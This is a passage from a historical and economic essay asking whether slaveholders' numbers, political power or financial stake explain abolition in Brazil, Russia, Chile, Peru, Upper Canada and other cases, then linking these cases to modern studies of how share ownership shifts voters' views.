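In October 1886, after two slaves died from a court-ordered flogging, parliament banned the whip as a legal punishment. Discipline then broke down, as owners had predicted. In 1887 slaves began leaving plantations in São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Rio in unprecedented numbers, and abolitionists arranged transport and hiding places in the cities. Cotegipe's government sent police and soldiers after them, but many junior officers disliked the work. In October 1887 the president of the Military Club, an officers' association, petitioned Princess Isabel, who was acting as regent for her father, to excuse the army from pursuing runaways. Bethell reports that the petition succeeded.

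Many São Paulo planters then gave up and freed about 100,000 slaves in the first months of 1888. By then the province had almost none left, and the coffee harvest hardly suffered. In March Isabel replaced Cotegipe with João Alfredo Correia de Oliveira, another Conservative, who had once proposed that slavery end in 1922. He introduced the abolition bill two months later.

But the collapse was far from complete. The national register of 1887 had listed about 720,000 slaves, so the law must still have freed several hundred thousand people. Many were in Rio province, where few immigrants had come to the plantations and indebted planters owned little of value except their slaves. By abolishing slavery, parliament took these planters' remaining wealth over the objections of their deputies.

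The collapse does not support the power version either. Apart from a few by-elections, the Chamber of 1888 had the same members as the Chamber of 1886, which had shown no interest in further emancipation. Planters had not lost their seats or their patrons. But their slave property had lost value, and there is evidence of this from before the final vote. In Rio's coffee districts, the price of a slave peaked in the late 1870s at about four times its level in the early 1850s. By 1885 parliament was setting official compensation prices far above market prices.

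Brazil comes close to refuting the power version as it stands, but a count of how many deputies owned slaves is still missing. A defender of the power version could answer that controlling a legislature means little without an army that will enforce its laws. That fairly describes Brazil in 1887, but it changes the claim, which was about who makes the decision.

The stake version fits better, but owners' losses were small in 1888 partly because slaves had already left. In Britain and New York, legislators had reduced owners' losses by paying them or by delaying abolition.

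### Why did so few free Brazilians defend slavery?

Drescher finds Brazil's planters surprisingly weak compared with those in the other slave societies of the Americas. They accepted the end of the African slave trade in 1850 and the law of 1871 without seriously threatening to secede. Jamaican planters talked openly of secession in 1831 over much less. During the debate of 1871, supporters of the bill spoke to thousands of people in the theatres of the capital, Rio de Janeiro, although the surrounding province was one of the main centres of slavery. Nobody could have held such meetings in New Orleans in the 1850s.

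Drescher's main explanation is race. In the American South, nearly all free people were white, so planters could appeal to white solidarity even among those who owned no slaves. In Brazil, free people who were black or of mixed race made up more than 40% of the whole population in 1872. A defence of slavery based on white solidarity would have excluded much of the free population, and most Brazilian planters did not try one. They argued instead that the economy needed slaves and that change should be slow, which gave free labourers who owned no slaves little reason to help them.

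So the non-owners mostly did not intervene, and some worked against slavery. Abolitionists founded about 230 associations between 1878 and 1885. In the last years of slavery, free people went onto plantations to encourage slaves to leave, with little fear of reprisals from neighbours. Drescher thinks this was unique among plantation societies. The supporters of abolition therefore included many people who could not vote. But historians have found that the movement attracted relatively few former slaves and poor free people of mixed race until close to the end.

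Drescher estimates that this popular movement shortened Brazilian slavery by perhaps ten or fifteen years. The law of 1871 had already ensured that by about 1900 the remaining slaves would be few and old, and he doubts that their owners would have tried very hard to keep them.

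## Did other ruling classes free the workers they owned?

Britain, the northern states, the South and Brazil are too few cases to show that abolition requires any particular condition. *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* counts about thirty abolitions in the Americas between 1777 and 1888, and European rulers were freeing serfs in the same period. Monarchs and small republics made some of these decisions, and colonial legislatures and overseas governments made others.

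### Why did the tsar free the nobles' serfs?

Russian serfs farmed plots for their own households and owed their landlord labour or a regular payment called quitrent. Landlords could raise these dues almost at will, and could sell, lease or flog the serfs, so ending serfdom took from them something close to ownership of people. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) puts serfs at 43% of the rural population of European Russia in 1858. The nobles who owned them were less than 1% of the empire's population, according to the historian Moon.

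Only Tsar Alexander II's consent was legally necessary, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the deciders owned serfs. The power version can still apply, because a monarch who depends on serf-owners may not dare to act against them. Alexander's grandfather, Paul I, died in a palace coup in 1801. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen 2015) cites a historian who traced the coup partly to nobles' anger at decrees guaranteeing serfs a minimum of land. The next two tsars considered emancipation but shelved it, apart from a reform in the Baltic provinces.

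Nobles also staffed the state. Kiselev and Mironenko (1991), in *Russian bureaucratic ruling elite*, used service records to count the serfs that high officials owned. The share who owned none rose from 26% in 1802 to 35% in 1825, and in the central offices it reached 42%. They argue that officials who lived on their careers later allowed the tsar to act against the landed nobility. That is plausible, but most high officials still owned serfs in 1825, and the share with more than 500 had grown from 14% to 21%, by the figures in their table. The records stop 36 years before emancipation.

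Russia's defeat by Britain, France and their allies in the Crimean War (1853–56) convinced the government that the country had fallen behind. Alexander also feared a peasant revolt. In an 1856 speech cited by Finkel and colleagues, he argued to Moscow's nobles that the government should abolish serfdom before the serfs did it themselves. He began by inviting nobles to propose terms. Dolbilov, in *The Emancipation Reform of 1861 in Russia*, notes that the first invitation went to three western provinces where almost all the nobles were Polish, and doubts that Alexander could have started with a Russian province. Nearly fifty provincial committees of nobles then wrote plans, but the small group of officials and their allies who drafted the law were reluctant to use them. When nobles organised protests, the government dismissed some of their elected leaders and exiled two.

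The nobles had a lot to lose, since serfs still had a positive market value in the last years of serfdom. The law of 1861 gave serfs their personal freedom without charge but made them buy land at a price based on their quitrent. If a man owed 9 roubles a year, the law treated this as a 6% return and set the price at 150 roubles. The state advanced 120 roubles to the landlord, which the peasants repaid over 49 years, and the peasants owed the landlord the other 30. Many serfs had earned their quitrent from crafts or trade, so the price of the land also compensated the landlord for some of the labour he was losing.

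Many landlords received little of this money. Markevich and Zhuravskaya report that by 1858 landlords had mortgaged about 63% of all serfs to state lenders, and the state deducted those debts from what it paid. The debts also suggest that the nobles relied on the government for credit, just as it relied on them for officials.

The nobles fared better when the law was carried out. Landlords drafted the charters that set each village's plots and dues, and Finkel and colleagues report that about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863 had no peasant signature. Soviet historians calculated that landlords kept up to a third of the land peasants had farmed. Emancipation was meant to prevent unrest, but unrest among former serfs rose sharply after 1861. Finkel and colleagues attribute the rise largely to the nobles' control over how the reform worked locally.

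The power version fits Russia if Alexander was strong enough to overrule the nobles. He evidently was in 1861, but an observer in 1855 would have had good reason to doubt it.

Russia's Baltic provinces are harder to reconcile with the claim. Assemblies of landowning nobles, nearly all of whom owned serfs, agreed to laws that freed the serfs there between 1816 and 1819. Of these cases, this comes closest to a body of owners voting away its own property. But the nobles did not decide alone, because Tsar Alexander I had pressed them and had the final word. They also gave up very little, since they kept all the land and their former serfs had to go on working for them as hired labourers.

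### How much did the Spanish American republics give up?

Slaves were only about 1.6% of the population of mainland Spanish America when abolition began there, according to *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*. Most of the republics first freed the children of slaves and did not end slavery completely until decades later.

Chile moved faster than most: in 1811 its congress banned slave imports and freed children born from then on, but left existing slaves in bondage. Congress called slavery repugnant to humanity but deferred to "the interest of the current masters", according to the text in the Free Womb Project's *Chile, 1811*. By 1823 Chile had perhaps 4,000 slaves, well under 1% of its population, and many of these slaves were household servants in Santiago.

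In June 1823 the Chilean senator José Miguel Infante proposed freeing all the country's slaves. Infante Martin (2023), in *José Miguel Infante*, describes the dispute that followed between the Senate and the head of government, Supreme Director Ramón Freire. Freire's minister, Mariano Egaña, replied that the government agreed in principle but could not take citizens' property without compensation, which it could not afford. The Senate insisted, calling the owners' possession unjust. Freire gave way on 21 July, but a week later the government issued a regulation that left the law largely without effect until the constitution of December 1823 settled the matter. The historians González and Araya have studied a petition in which women slaveholders asked Freire to repeal abolition.

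Nobody seems to have counted how many of the senators owned slaves. Some probably did, since senators came from the class that kept household slaves, but that does not show that owners controlled the Senate. Chile is a better test of the stake version. Its owners lost the full value of their adult slaves without compensation. Neither Britain's nor New York's first emancipation law had imposed that loss on owners. But Chile had so few slaves that most of the people deciding could not have had much to lose.

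Peru had about 25,000 slaves in 1854, many of them on coastal estates. Ramón Castilla, a former president leading a revolt against the government of José Rufino Echenique, abolished slavery by decree that December. Echenique had just offered freedom to slaves who joined his army, so both sides were competing for soldiers. Castilla promised owners 300 pesos for each slave, which the state could afford because it was earning so much from selling guano, or seabird droppings, to European farmers as fertiliser. Slaveholders had influence in Peru, but a commander made this decision during a civil war, so it does not show that a government of owners would free slaves in peacetime. Venezuela is closer to a peacetime test, since its congress voted for abolition in March 1854. It too promised compensation, much of which owners never received.

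### What did Upper Canada's slaveholders agree to?

In Upper Canada, a British colony in what is now southern Ontario, a bill needed the consent of the elected assembly, the appointed Legislative Council and the lieutenant-governor, John Graves Simcoe. According to Ontario Heritage Trust's *Chloe Cooley and the limitation of slavery in Ontario*, at least six of the 16 assembly members owned slaves. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *1793 Act to Limit Slavery in Upper Canada* counts 20 slaveholders in the assembly and ten in the Legislative Council over the colony's first six parliaments, but does not give the total number of members.

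In March 1793 a settler named Adam Vrooman tied up Chloe Cooley, a woman he enslaved, and took her across the Niagara River to sell her in New York. Simcoe, who had spoken against slavery as an MP in London, used the incident to seek abolition. The attorney general introduced a bill, which he said met "much opposition but little argument". A compromise version became law within three weeks.

Upper Canada's act banned the import of slaves but freed nobody already in the colony. Children born to enslaved mothers would go free at 25, and owners could still sell slaves across the border. Losing a slave at 25 cost the owner about 9% of the adult price, discounted to the child's birth at the 10% return that Goldin used in her study of American emancipation laws. American refugees loyal to Britain had brought only 500 to 700 slaves to the colony.

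Even so, the assembly soon had second thoughts, and in 1798 it passed a bill to let new settlers bring slaves with them. The Legislative Council let the bill die. Owners or their sympathisers would accept a slow end to slavery, but they did not reliably support it.

### Did it help to have a distant government decide?

France had few slaveholders among its own people, and most of its slaves lived far away in the Caribbean, but these conditions were not enough to end slavery early and permanently. France abolished slavery in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802 to revive the sugar colonies. From 1831 to 1845 abolition came up repeatedly in the Chamber of Deputies, but the deputies never passed it. Fewer than one French person in a hundred could vote in elections to the Chamber.

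A revolution in February 1848 overthrew the French monarchy. The provisional government decreed abolition on 27 April, a few days after a general election and before the new assembly could meet, so neither the old voters nor the new ones decided the question. The assembly later granted the owners about £5 million. Slaves in Martinique revolted in May, before the decree arrived, and the governor freed them at once.

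Spain kept slavery for longer. Blackburn (2017), in *Why the Second Slavery?*, estimates that Cuba had only about 2,000 planters around 1860, but argues that its leading men manipulated Spanish politics to protect their interests. They did so even while Spain's parliament excluded Cuban deputies, from 1837 to 1879. The Spanish treasury also relied on Cuban revenue, so people in Spain who owned no slaves stood to lose if the sugar estates were disrupted.

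A rebellion in Cuba from 1868 to 1878 weakened slavery, because the rebels freed slaves and Spain offered freedom to slaves who fought on its side. Spain's parliament freed slaves' newborn children and elderly slaves in 1870, and ended slavery in name in 1880. Former slaves still had to work for their old masters for up to eight more years, but Spain ended this requirement early, in 1886.

In Puerto Rico, Spain's other Caribbean colony, slaves were about 7% of the population in the 1860s, compared with about a quarter in Cuba. Puerto Rico's commissioners in Madrid, some of them from slaveholding families, asked for immediate abolition in 1867, while Cuba's commissioners wanted gradual abolition with compensation. The same government ruled both islands, so the contrast supports the stake version.

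Distant governments found it easier to pay owners in cash, since most of their taxpayers owned no slaves. Britain, France, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands did so, as did Spain in Puerto Rico. Brazil and the northern US states compensated owners mainly with the labour of slaves' children, and Russia made the freed serfs pay the compensation.

In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, the enslaved took power from those who had ruled them. They were 89% of the population in 1789. The planters were quarrelling with Paris over who should govern, and Portail Esclavage Réunion's *Abolition slavery* notes that France's National Assembly dissolved the colonial assembly in October 1790. The slaves revolted the next year, and in 1793 French commissioners who needed soldiers against Spain and Britain declared them free. In 1794 France extended to its other colonies the abolition that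 the revolt had already won in Saint-Domingue. Napoleon's army failed to restore slavery there, and Haiti became independent in 1804. In 1825, with French warships offshore, Haiti agreed to compensate the former planters.

### How do the cases compare?

Each version of the claim sets a condition for abolition: owners must be few, must not control the decision, or must have little to lose. In the table, "fits" means that slavery or serfdom ended where the condition held, or survived where it did not. "Against" means that it ended where the condition did not hold. "Not enough" means that it survived where the condition held.

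| Case | Who decided | Owners among them | Number | Power | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern states, 1780–1804 | State legislatures | Up to about 14% of families; probably just over half of New York's Senate | Fits | Against in New York, narrowly | Fits |
| Upper Canada, 1793 | Assembly, council and governor | At least 6 of 16 assembly members | Probably fits | Unclear | Fits |
| Saint-Domingue, 1793–94 | The enslaved, by revolt | None | Outside the claim | Outside the claim | Outside the claim |
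| Baltic provinces, 1816–19 | Noble assemblies and the tsar | Nearly all of the assemblies | Against, but the tsar pressed | Against, but the tsar pressed | Fits |
| Chile, 1823 | Senate and Supreme Director | No count | Probably fits | Unclear | Probably fits |
| Britain, 1833 | Parliament | Under a tenth of the Commons | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| French colonies, 1848 | Provisional government in Paris | Very few | Fits | Fits | Fits |
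| Peru, 1854 | Rebel commander | No count | No test | Unclear | Fits |
| Russia, 1861 | Tsar | Most high officials in 1825 | No test | Unclear | Partly fits |
| Maryland and Missouri, 1864–65 | Conventions of Unionists, and voters in Maryland | 12% to 13% of families in 1860 | Fits | Fits | Partly fits |
| Thirteenth Amendment, 1865 | Congress and three-quarters of the states | Few in Congress, with the seceded states absent | Fits | Fits | Fits |
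| Cuba, 1880 | Spanish parliament and king | Very few | Fits | Unclear | Fits |
| Brazil, 1888 | Parliament and regent | No count; landowners dominant | Unclear | Probably against | Partly fits |
| Southern states before 1861 | State legislatures | 3% to 49% of families; 41% to 86% of legislators | Not enough | Fits in most | Fits |
| Delaware, 1861–65 | State legislature | 3% of families | Not enough | Unclear | Not enough |
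| Kentucky, to 1865 | State legislature | 23% of families; 61% of legislators in 1860 | Not enough | Fits | Not enough |

### Why is this weaker evidence than it looks?

Most of the rows are abolitions, and choosing cases by their outcome can make almost any common condition look necessary. Suppose that owners were a minority of voters in 95% of places with slavery, whether or not they abolished it. Ten abolitions picked at random would then all have a slaveholding minority about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even if the number of owners made no difference. The number version's good record is therefore weak evidence for it.

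A different bias favors the stake version. Supporters of abolition usually had to soften a bill before it could pass, so the laws that passed tend to be those that cost owners little. Testing whether the low cost mattered also requires looking at low-cost proposals that failed, such as Virginia's in 1832 and Delaware's in 1861–62. A full test would include every year in which a legislature could have ended slavery but did not, and nobody has assembled the slaveholder shares for those years.

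The number of cases "against" the power version also doesn't measure how often slaveholding governments abolished slavery, since Brazil, Russia and Upper Canada are in the table partly because they looked like possible counterexamples.

The cases also influenced one another. The statistician Francis Galton objected in 1889 that societies which had copied a custom from a common source should not count as separate evidence. British pressure is the most obvious common source. British warships forced Brazil to stop importing slaves, and British diplomats pushed Spain into treaties against the slave trade. Britain also made ending the trade a condition of commercial treaties with several Spanish American republics. French legislators had the British abolition of 1833 as a model. Upper Canada's governor was a former British MP, and even Russia acted after losing a war to Britain and its allies.

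Britain had the least influence on the northern gradual laws, the Baltic reform, Chile's abolition and the American wartime abolitions. These cases are not all independent of each other, because New York modelled its law on Pennsylvania's, and abolition in Maryland, abolition in Missouri and the Thirteenth Amendment all resulted from the Civil War.

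## Does spreading ownership widely create defenders of it?

The claim about numbers is hard to test because nobody has documented a slave society in which most voters owned slaves. In the 1850s, though, some southerners proposed to create one. They wanted to reopen the slave trade with Africa so that more white men could afford slaves, and they expected that a man who bought even one would start voting like a slaveholder.

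### The plan to make every white man an owner

Congress had banned slave imports from 1808. Leonidas Spratt, who edited a Charleston newspaper, was a leading campaigner for lifting the ban. Some of his reasons had little to do with poor whites. For example, importing slaves would have given the South more seats in the House of Representatives, because each slave counted as three-fifths of a person when Congress divided the seats among the states.

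He also worried about white southerners who owned no slaves. In an 1858 speech to South Carolina's legislature, Spratt said that the South had "3,000,000 masters without slaves". He reached that figure by counting all six million white southerners, including children, as masters and allotting the slaves at roughly one per master. The real number was higher, since about three-quarters of families in the slave states held no slaves.

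Spratt expected these people to wear slavery down rather than abolish it, because he thought abolition would ruin them too. White workmen who competed with slaves would vote to keep slaves out of one trade after another and to tax slaveholders, until the slaveholders sold their slaves elsewhere. He believed slavery had left New York and New Jersey this way, and was already leaving Delaware, Maryland and the larger southern cities.

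Spratt's remedy was a lower price. His *Foreign Slave Trade* (1858) put the cost of an able-bodied slave at $1,000, which a labourer took years to save and might not dare to risk on one purchase. An importer could land an African for about $50 and sell him at a good profit for $150. At that price, Spratt thought, nearly every white man would buy. Someone with one slave would be "as much a slave owner as if he held a hundred", and white southerners would "cast their votes from the same position". In Kansas, where settlers were fighting over whether to allow slavery, he predicted that even its opponents would become keen to spread it if they bought a slave for $150.

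Spratt's best evidence was South Carolina, where slaves outnumbered white people, nearly every legislator owned slaves, and no party questioned slavery. But he also mentioned that, contrary to his theory, when southerners talked of resisting if an antislavery candidate won the presidency in 1856, the South Carolina militia brigade most ready to act came from the district with the smallest proportion of slaves. He argued that such men would fight for the South but not necessarily for slavery. Western Virginia later fitted his theory better, since it had few slaves and refused to secede.

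### Why did slaveholders turn the plan down?

The obvious objection was that imports would lower the price of the slaves planters already owned. Spratt, whose pamphlet is the source for the objections given here, answered that planters would be buying slaves, not selling them. Planters in debt, he argued, could double their workforce and pay their creditors from the extra crops. Slaves born in America might gain value, because they could train the newcomers.

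Spratt's own figures undermine this answer. He estimated that training an imported slave would cost another $50. If a planter could get a trained worker for $100, or for $200 after the importer's profit, nobody would pay $1,000 for one born in Virginia. A planter's 20 slaves, worth $20,000 at the old price he gave, would have been worth $3,000 at the new one. If prices had stayed high, the labourer still could not have afforded a slave, and the plan would have created no new owners.

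The plan could also have backfired politically. At Spratt's prices, the South's 3.5 million slaves were worth $3.5 billion. Doubling their number and lowering the price to $150 would have cut the total to about $1.05 billion. Many more voters would have owned slaves, but with much less money tied up in each one, and a government could have bought out every owner for less than a third of the earlier cost. This would have made slavery safer if its protection depended on how many voters owned slaves, but might have made it easier to end if what mattered was how much each owner stood to lose.

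Some planters also feared that a larger workforce would flood the market with cotton. Spratt said that slaves could grow sugar, rice or grain instead, and that the South relied too much on cotton. Others thought it wrong to take people from Africa. Spratt replied that if taking a man was wrong, so was keeping him, so a slaveholder could not condemn the trade without condemning slavery. His argument was consistent, but accepting it meant giving up the distinction between the trade and slavery, which many slaveholders found comfortable.

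Historians have mostly treated the campaign as an attempt by rich planters to strengthen their hold on the South. *Securing the 'Interests' of the South* (2010) argues that at least two of the campaign's supporters, the Irish-Americans John Mitchel and Andrew Magrath, thought imports would benefit all white people. Whatever the campaigners' motives, people who already owned slaves would have borne the losses.

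Those owners had the power to stop it. In 1859 a southern commercial convention called for repealing the ban on the African slave trade, but repeal needed northern votes in Congress, and no southern state legalised imports in defiance of federal law. Secession removed the need for northern votes, but the Confederate constitution banned the trade anyway. The new government wanted Virginia to join, and Virginia's owners earned a great deal by selling slaves to the cotton states. It also wanted recognition from Britain, which had spent decades suppressing the African trade.

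Spratt, in *The Philosophy of Secession* (1861), protested that the ban would leave half of Virginia's million white people with no connection to slavery. He saw the same danger at home in Charleston, where buyers from further west had taken as many as 10,000 slaves out of the city in ten years and white labourers from elsewhere had replaced them. He expected these labourers to gain control of the city's elections and vote to restrict slave labour. He warned that slavery might need a second revolution, this time against democracy inside the South.

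Spratt could create new slaveholders only by making slaves cheaper, which would have taken wealth from existing slaveholders. So the people with most to lose from abolition refused to give up wealth to gain allies. Owners who sell shares in a company to the public do not face this problem, because they receive the market price.

### Could the hope of owning a slave do the same work?

James De Bow, a New Orleans editor who had once run the federal census, offered non-owners an argument that did not depend on importing more slaves. He wrote it as a letter in December 1860, and the 1860 Association, a secessionist group in Charleston, printed it as a pamphlet titled *The Interest in Slavery of the Southern Non-Slaveholder*. His own magazine reprinted it the next month.

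De Bow began by enlarging the number of slaveholders. The 1850 census had found 347,255, which he multiplied by the size of a family to get about two million. He then claimed that no other kind of property in the world, including land, houses and company shares, had so many owners in proportion to the population. He wrote that half the families in South Carolina, Mississippi and Louisiana held slaves, while only two in seven families in four New England states owned farmland. The comparison was unfair because he had left out the cities of the three southern states but apparently not those of New England.

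De Bow then listed ten reasons why people without slaves should defend slavery. Most applied even to those who would never own a slave. According to his figures, a bricklayer earned $2.50 to $3.50 a day in New Orleans, Charleston or Nashville, but no more than $2 in northern cities. He also argued that slavery gave the poorest white man a rank above every black person. If it ended, he wrote, rich planters could leave, but poor whites would have to stay and live among the freed slaves as equals, which he expected his readers to find intolerable.

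Three of the ten reasons were about future ownership: a careful man could buy a slave within a few years, most large planters had started with none, and men who never bought one could expect their children to own slaves. De Bow guessed that the number of poor men who owned a slave had doubled in ten years.

That guess was badly wrong. Hacker and colleagues give 395,216 slaveholders in 1860, only 14% more than De Bow's figure for 1850. About half of all holders had fewer than five slaves in both years, so the number of small holders cannot have grown much faster than the total. Spratt understood the poor man's position better, because slaves had become harder to afford. The economic historian Williamson estimates that buying one slave on the eve of secession was like spending $180,000 or more today, twice the average of 14 years earlier. A labourer earning $1.50 a day, the top southern rate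 in De Bow's table, would have needed more than two years' wages to pay $1,000, even if he spent nothing on food or rent.

Still, the hope of someday owning slaves had some basis, since nearly a third of white southern men over 50 held them. That hope gave men a reason to defend slavery before they owned any slaves, much as a young worker who has just started paying into a pension has a reason to protect shares the fund hasn't bought yet.

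De Bow and Brown both addressed non-owners that year. Brown had answered the same question in September, in *Letter of Senator Albert Gallatin Brown of Mississippi*, saying that he was writing only for the few who did not already understand their interest in slavery. These tracts are evidence that secessionists thought some non-owners needed persuading, but we can learn little from them about how many non-owners agreed.

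### Was owning slaves more common than owning shares?

The historian Otto Olsen updated De Bow's comparison in an article in *Civil War History* (1972). *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives the comparison in its usual form, that only 2% of American families in the 1950s owned company shares worth as much as one slave in 1860. In the slave states of 1860, 26% of families held at least one slave. Holding that much wealth in slaves was therefore about 13 times as common as holding it in shares a century later.

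This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks slavery enriched only a few thousand planters, but it depends on a very high threshold. Nobody could buy a tenth of a slave on the open market, so a southern family with modest savings usually owned no slaves, while a family in the 1950s could own a few hundred dollars' worth of shares. The 2% figure leaves out these small shareholders, as well as other kinds of property. More than half of American households owned their homes by 1950, and for most of them the house was a much larger investment than any shares.

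The comparison is also weak evidence that slavery survived because ownership was widespread. In the 1950s, hardly any American families had much money in shares, yet voters left corporate property alone, which suggests that it didn't need a large class of substantial owners to protect it. Voters might have had reasons other than ownership, such as jobs or a general belief in private property, just as white southerners who owned no slaves had other reasons to keep slavery.

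### Do people vote differently once they own shares?

Politicians have also applied Spratt's argument to shares. In 2004 President George W. Bush campaigned to let Americans invest part of their social security contributions, which pay for state pensions, in the stock market. Bush promised savers better returns. According to *How do Markets Shape Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), some supporters also backed the plan because they believed that owning shares would lead people to favour low taxes and light regulation. The activist Grover Norquist thought that this change would give the Republicans a permanent majority. Congress never passed the plan, so these predictions were not tested.

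Shareholders are richer and older on average than other people, and people who already trust markets are more likely to buy shares. Comparing how the two groups vote therefore does not show whether ownership itself changes votes. To find that out, researchers need to study people who became owners for reasons unrelated to their politics.

Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013) studied Finns who became shareholders without deciding to invest, when several customer-owned companies became ordinary companies listed on the stock exchange. The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* reports that the vote share of right-of-centre parties then rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas.

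These customers had already owned the companies in a sense, but now they held shares that had a daily price and that they could sell. Kaustia and colleagues also looked at conversions in which the company did not list its shares, and concluded that tax, greater wealth and easier access to cash did not explain the shift. If that is right, the form of ownership matters, and a claim on a public fund might affect voters less than shares in their own names. However, the study measures how whole areas voted in the elections that followed, so it cannot show how many new shareholders changed their minds or how long any individual's change lasted.

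Margalit and Shayo instead ran an experiment with about 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. They chose 1,560 at random to receive £50 to invest over six weeks. Some traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. Others bought assets whose value followed the results of American baseball teams, and another group traded with pretend money. A control group received nothing. The researchers asked about politics in a separate, seemingly unrelated survey so that participants would not guess the experiment's purpose.

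Investing moved people to the right on questions about inequality, redistribution and whether success comes from luck. In VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, Margalit and Shayo put the average shift at 9% to 12% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. It was 11% to 14% for people who traded real shares with real money. The shifts from baseball assets and pretend money were too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that the excitement of trading was not the main cause. The effect largely persisted a year later.

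The clearest change was on a policy that would have spread ownership further. Trading real shares raised support for letting people invest their national insurance contributions in the stock market by 7.5 percentage points, from a base of about 24%. It did not change traders' views on spending to help the unemployed.

Evidence from Israel makes it less likely that people with shares vote to protect their money. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) studied 1,345 Jewish voters before the general election of March 2015. They gave 1,036 of these voters, chosen at random, either Israeli or Palestinian shares or a voucher for buying shares, worth about $50 or $100. Participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding each week and lost that tenth if they made no decision.

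The right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, got 36% of the vote in the control group and 4 to 5 points less among people offered assets. The left-wing parties, which wanted to restart talks, got 25% in the control group and 4 to 6 points more among people offered assets. Peace tends to raise share prices in both economies, so shareholders had a financial reason to vote this way. But Jha and Shayo had made a third of the investors sell everything before election day, and the effect on these people was at least as large. A stake of $50 also had almost as large an effect as one of $100.

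Jha and Shayo think following the market taught people about the economic cost of conflict. Participants became more optimistic about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy and more willing to accept specific concessions to get one. Their voting intentions still differed from the control group's a year later.

The English and Israeli participants moved in opposite political directions, but both towards policies that investors tend to see as good for share prices. For the Israelis this meant supporting peace, which also has strong moral arguments behind it. If they had learned from the market that peace lowered share prices, they might have moved away from it. A public that followed the share prices of companies owning bound workers would see those prices fall at any news of emancipation. It could come to think of freedom mainly as a threat to the economy, even if each person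 had only a few pounds at stake.

An effect of this size would matter in a close contest. If 52% of voters favoured freeing the workers and ownership shifted 5% of the electorate to the other side, the proposal would lose with 47%. If 60% favoured it, it would still pass. But nobody has run such an experiment on voters' views about owning people, which may be firmer than their views on pension policy.

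All of these people also knew that they were investors. In Israel, 69% of those who took up the offer made a trading decision at every opportunity. Someone whose employer pays into a pension fund may not look at it for years. Margalit and Shayo cite a commentator's observation that owners of individual shares are more conservative than people who invest only through a retirement account. That fits the idea that attention matters, but conservative people may also be more likely to pick their own shares.

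### How does a pension saver differ from a slaveholder?

A slaveholder's wealth was concentrated. The owner of a single slave lost the whole investment if that slave went free. Suppose a saver has £50,000 in a fund that keeps 2% of its money in a company with bound workers. If freeing them halved the company's value, the saver would lose £500, or 1% of the fund, which is less than the loss on an ordinary bad day in the stock market. But spreading the money limits the loss only if most companies do not rely on bound workers, because if nearly all of them did, their shares would fall together.

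Slaveholders also had to control the people they enslaved. They set the work, ordered the punishments and relied on patrols and courts to bring back anyone who ran away. This gave them a daily reason to care about the law of slavery, and perhaps to persuade themselves that it was just. Someone who saves through an investment fund gives no orders to workers at the companies it invests in, and may not know which companies those are. Britons who lived on annuities from Jamaican estates were about as remote from the people enslaved there.

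Owners who are distant from what they own have less motive to defend it, but they are also less likely to see what is wrong with it. A shareholder who never sees the workers has no reason to feel threatened by them and few occasions to feel sorry for them. Indifferent owners will not start a campaign for abolition, though they are better for it than hostile owners.

Most savers do not have a vote at company meetings either. If they invest through a fund, its managers usually cast the votes, and their interests can differ from the savers'. In 2018 Larry Fink, the head of the fund manager BlackRock, called on chief executives to make a positive contribution to society. They had reason to listen because BlackRock controlled large blocks of votes in their companies, although the money belonged to its clients. If the power version of the claim is right, such managers matter more than the millions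 of people they invest for.

### Would small owners vote against their own profits?

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that a company should do what its shareholders want, and that shareholders often want more than money. Milton Friedman had argued in 1970 that companies should pursue profit and let their owners give to good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if the owners can undo harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, and often they cannot. Once a company has poisoned a river, its shareholders cannot restore it for what the company would have spent to keep it clean.

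Bound labour is an extreme case of this. Shareholders could not use their dividends to give a worker back the years the company had taken, and only the company or the law could have freed the worker.

A simple sum shows why small owners might vote for freedom if someone asked them. Suppose that a policy would cost a company £100 million and benefit people outside it by £150 million. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company, and who values £1 for anyone else as much as *w* pounds for herself, should vote for the policy if

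*w* × (150 million − (1 − *s*) × 100 million) > *s* × 100 million.

The smaller a shareholder's stake, the less she has to care about others to vote for the policy. Suppose *w* is 0.001, so that she would give up at most a tenth of a penny to give a stranger £1. If she owns a millionth of the company, the policy costs her £100. The net benefit to everyone else is about £50 million, which she values at £50,000, so she votes yes. If she owned half the company, she would lose £50 million and value the £100 million net benefit to others at only £100,000, so she would vote no.

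This is the best argument that broad ownership would not protect bound labour, but it assumes that the voter counts the workers among the people who benefit. A white southerner who gave no weight to the welfare of slaves would have seen no benefit in freeing them, so the loss to other white people would have been a reason to vote no even if he owned nobody. Lincoln's plan to buy out Delaware's few slaveholders failed in the state's legislature in early 1862, although almost no white family there would have lost any money.

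The sum also assumes that someone asks the owners. ProMarket's *Where Friedman Was Wrong* explains that under the proposal mutual funds and pension funds would do most of the voting, and people would choose a fund that shared their values. Those who cannot leave their pension fund would vote occasionally on its general aims. They might still choose only profit. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* notes that shareholders who care only about money would vote down anything that cost them money. But some shareholders do care about other things. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a sharp increase in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes in ways that may lower the value of their own shares.

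The Norwegian public owns shares through a state oil fund that follows ethical rules. The state invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad, and by 2025 the fund held about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Under rules that date from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics recommends which companies the fund should avoid. The fund has excluded a number of companies, including makers of tobacco and nuclear weapons. In 2006 it excluded the retailer Walmart over labour abuses, including child labour at suppliers, and it lifted the exclusion in 2019.

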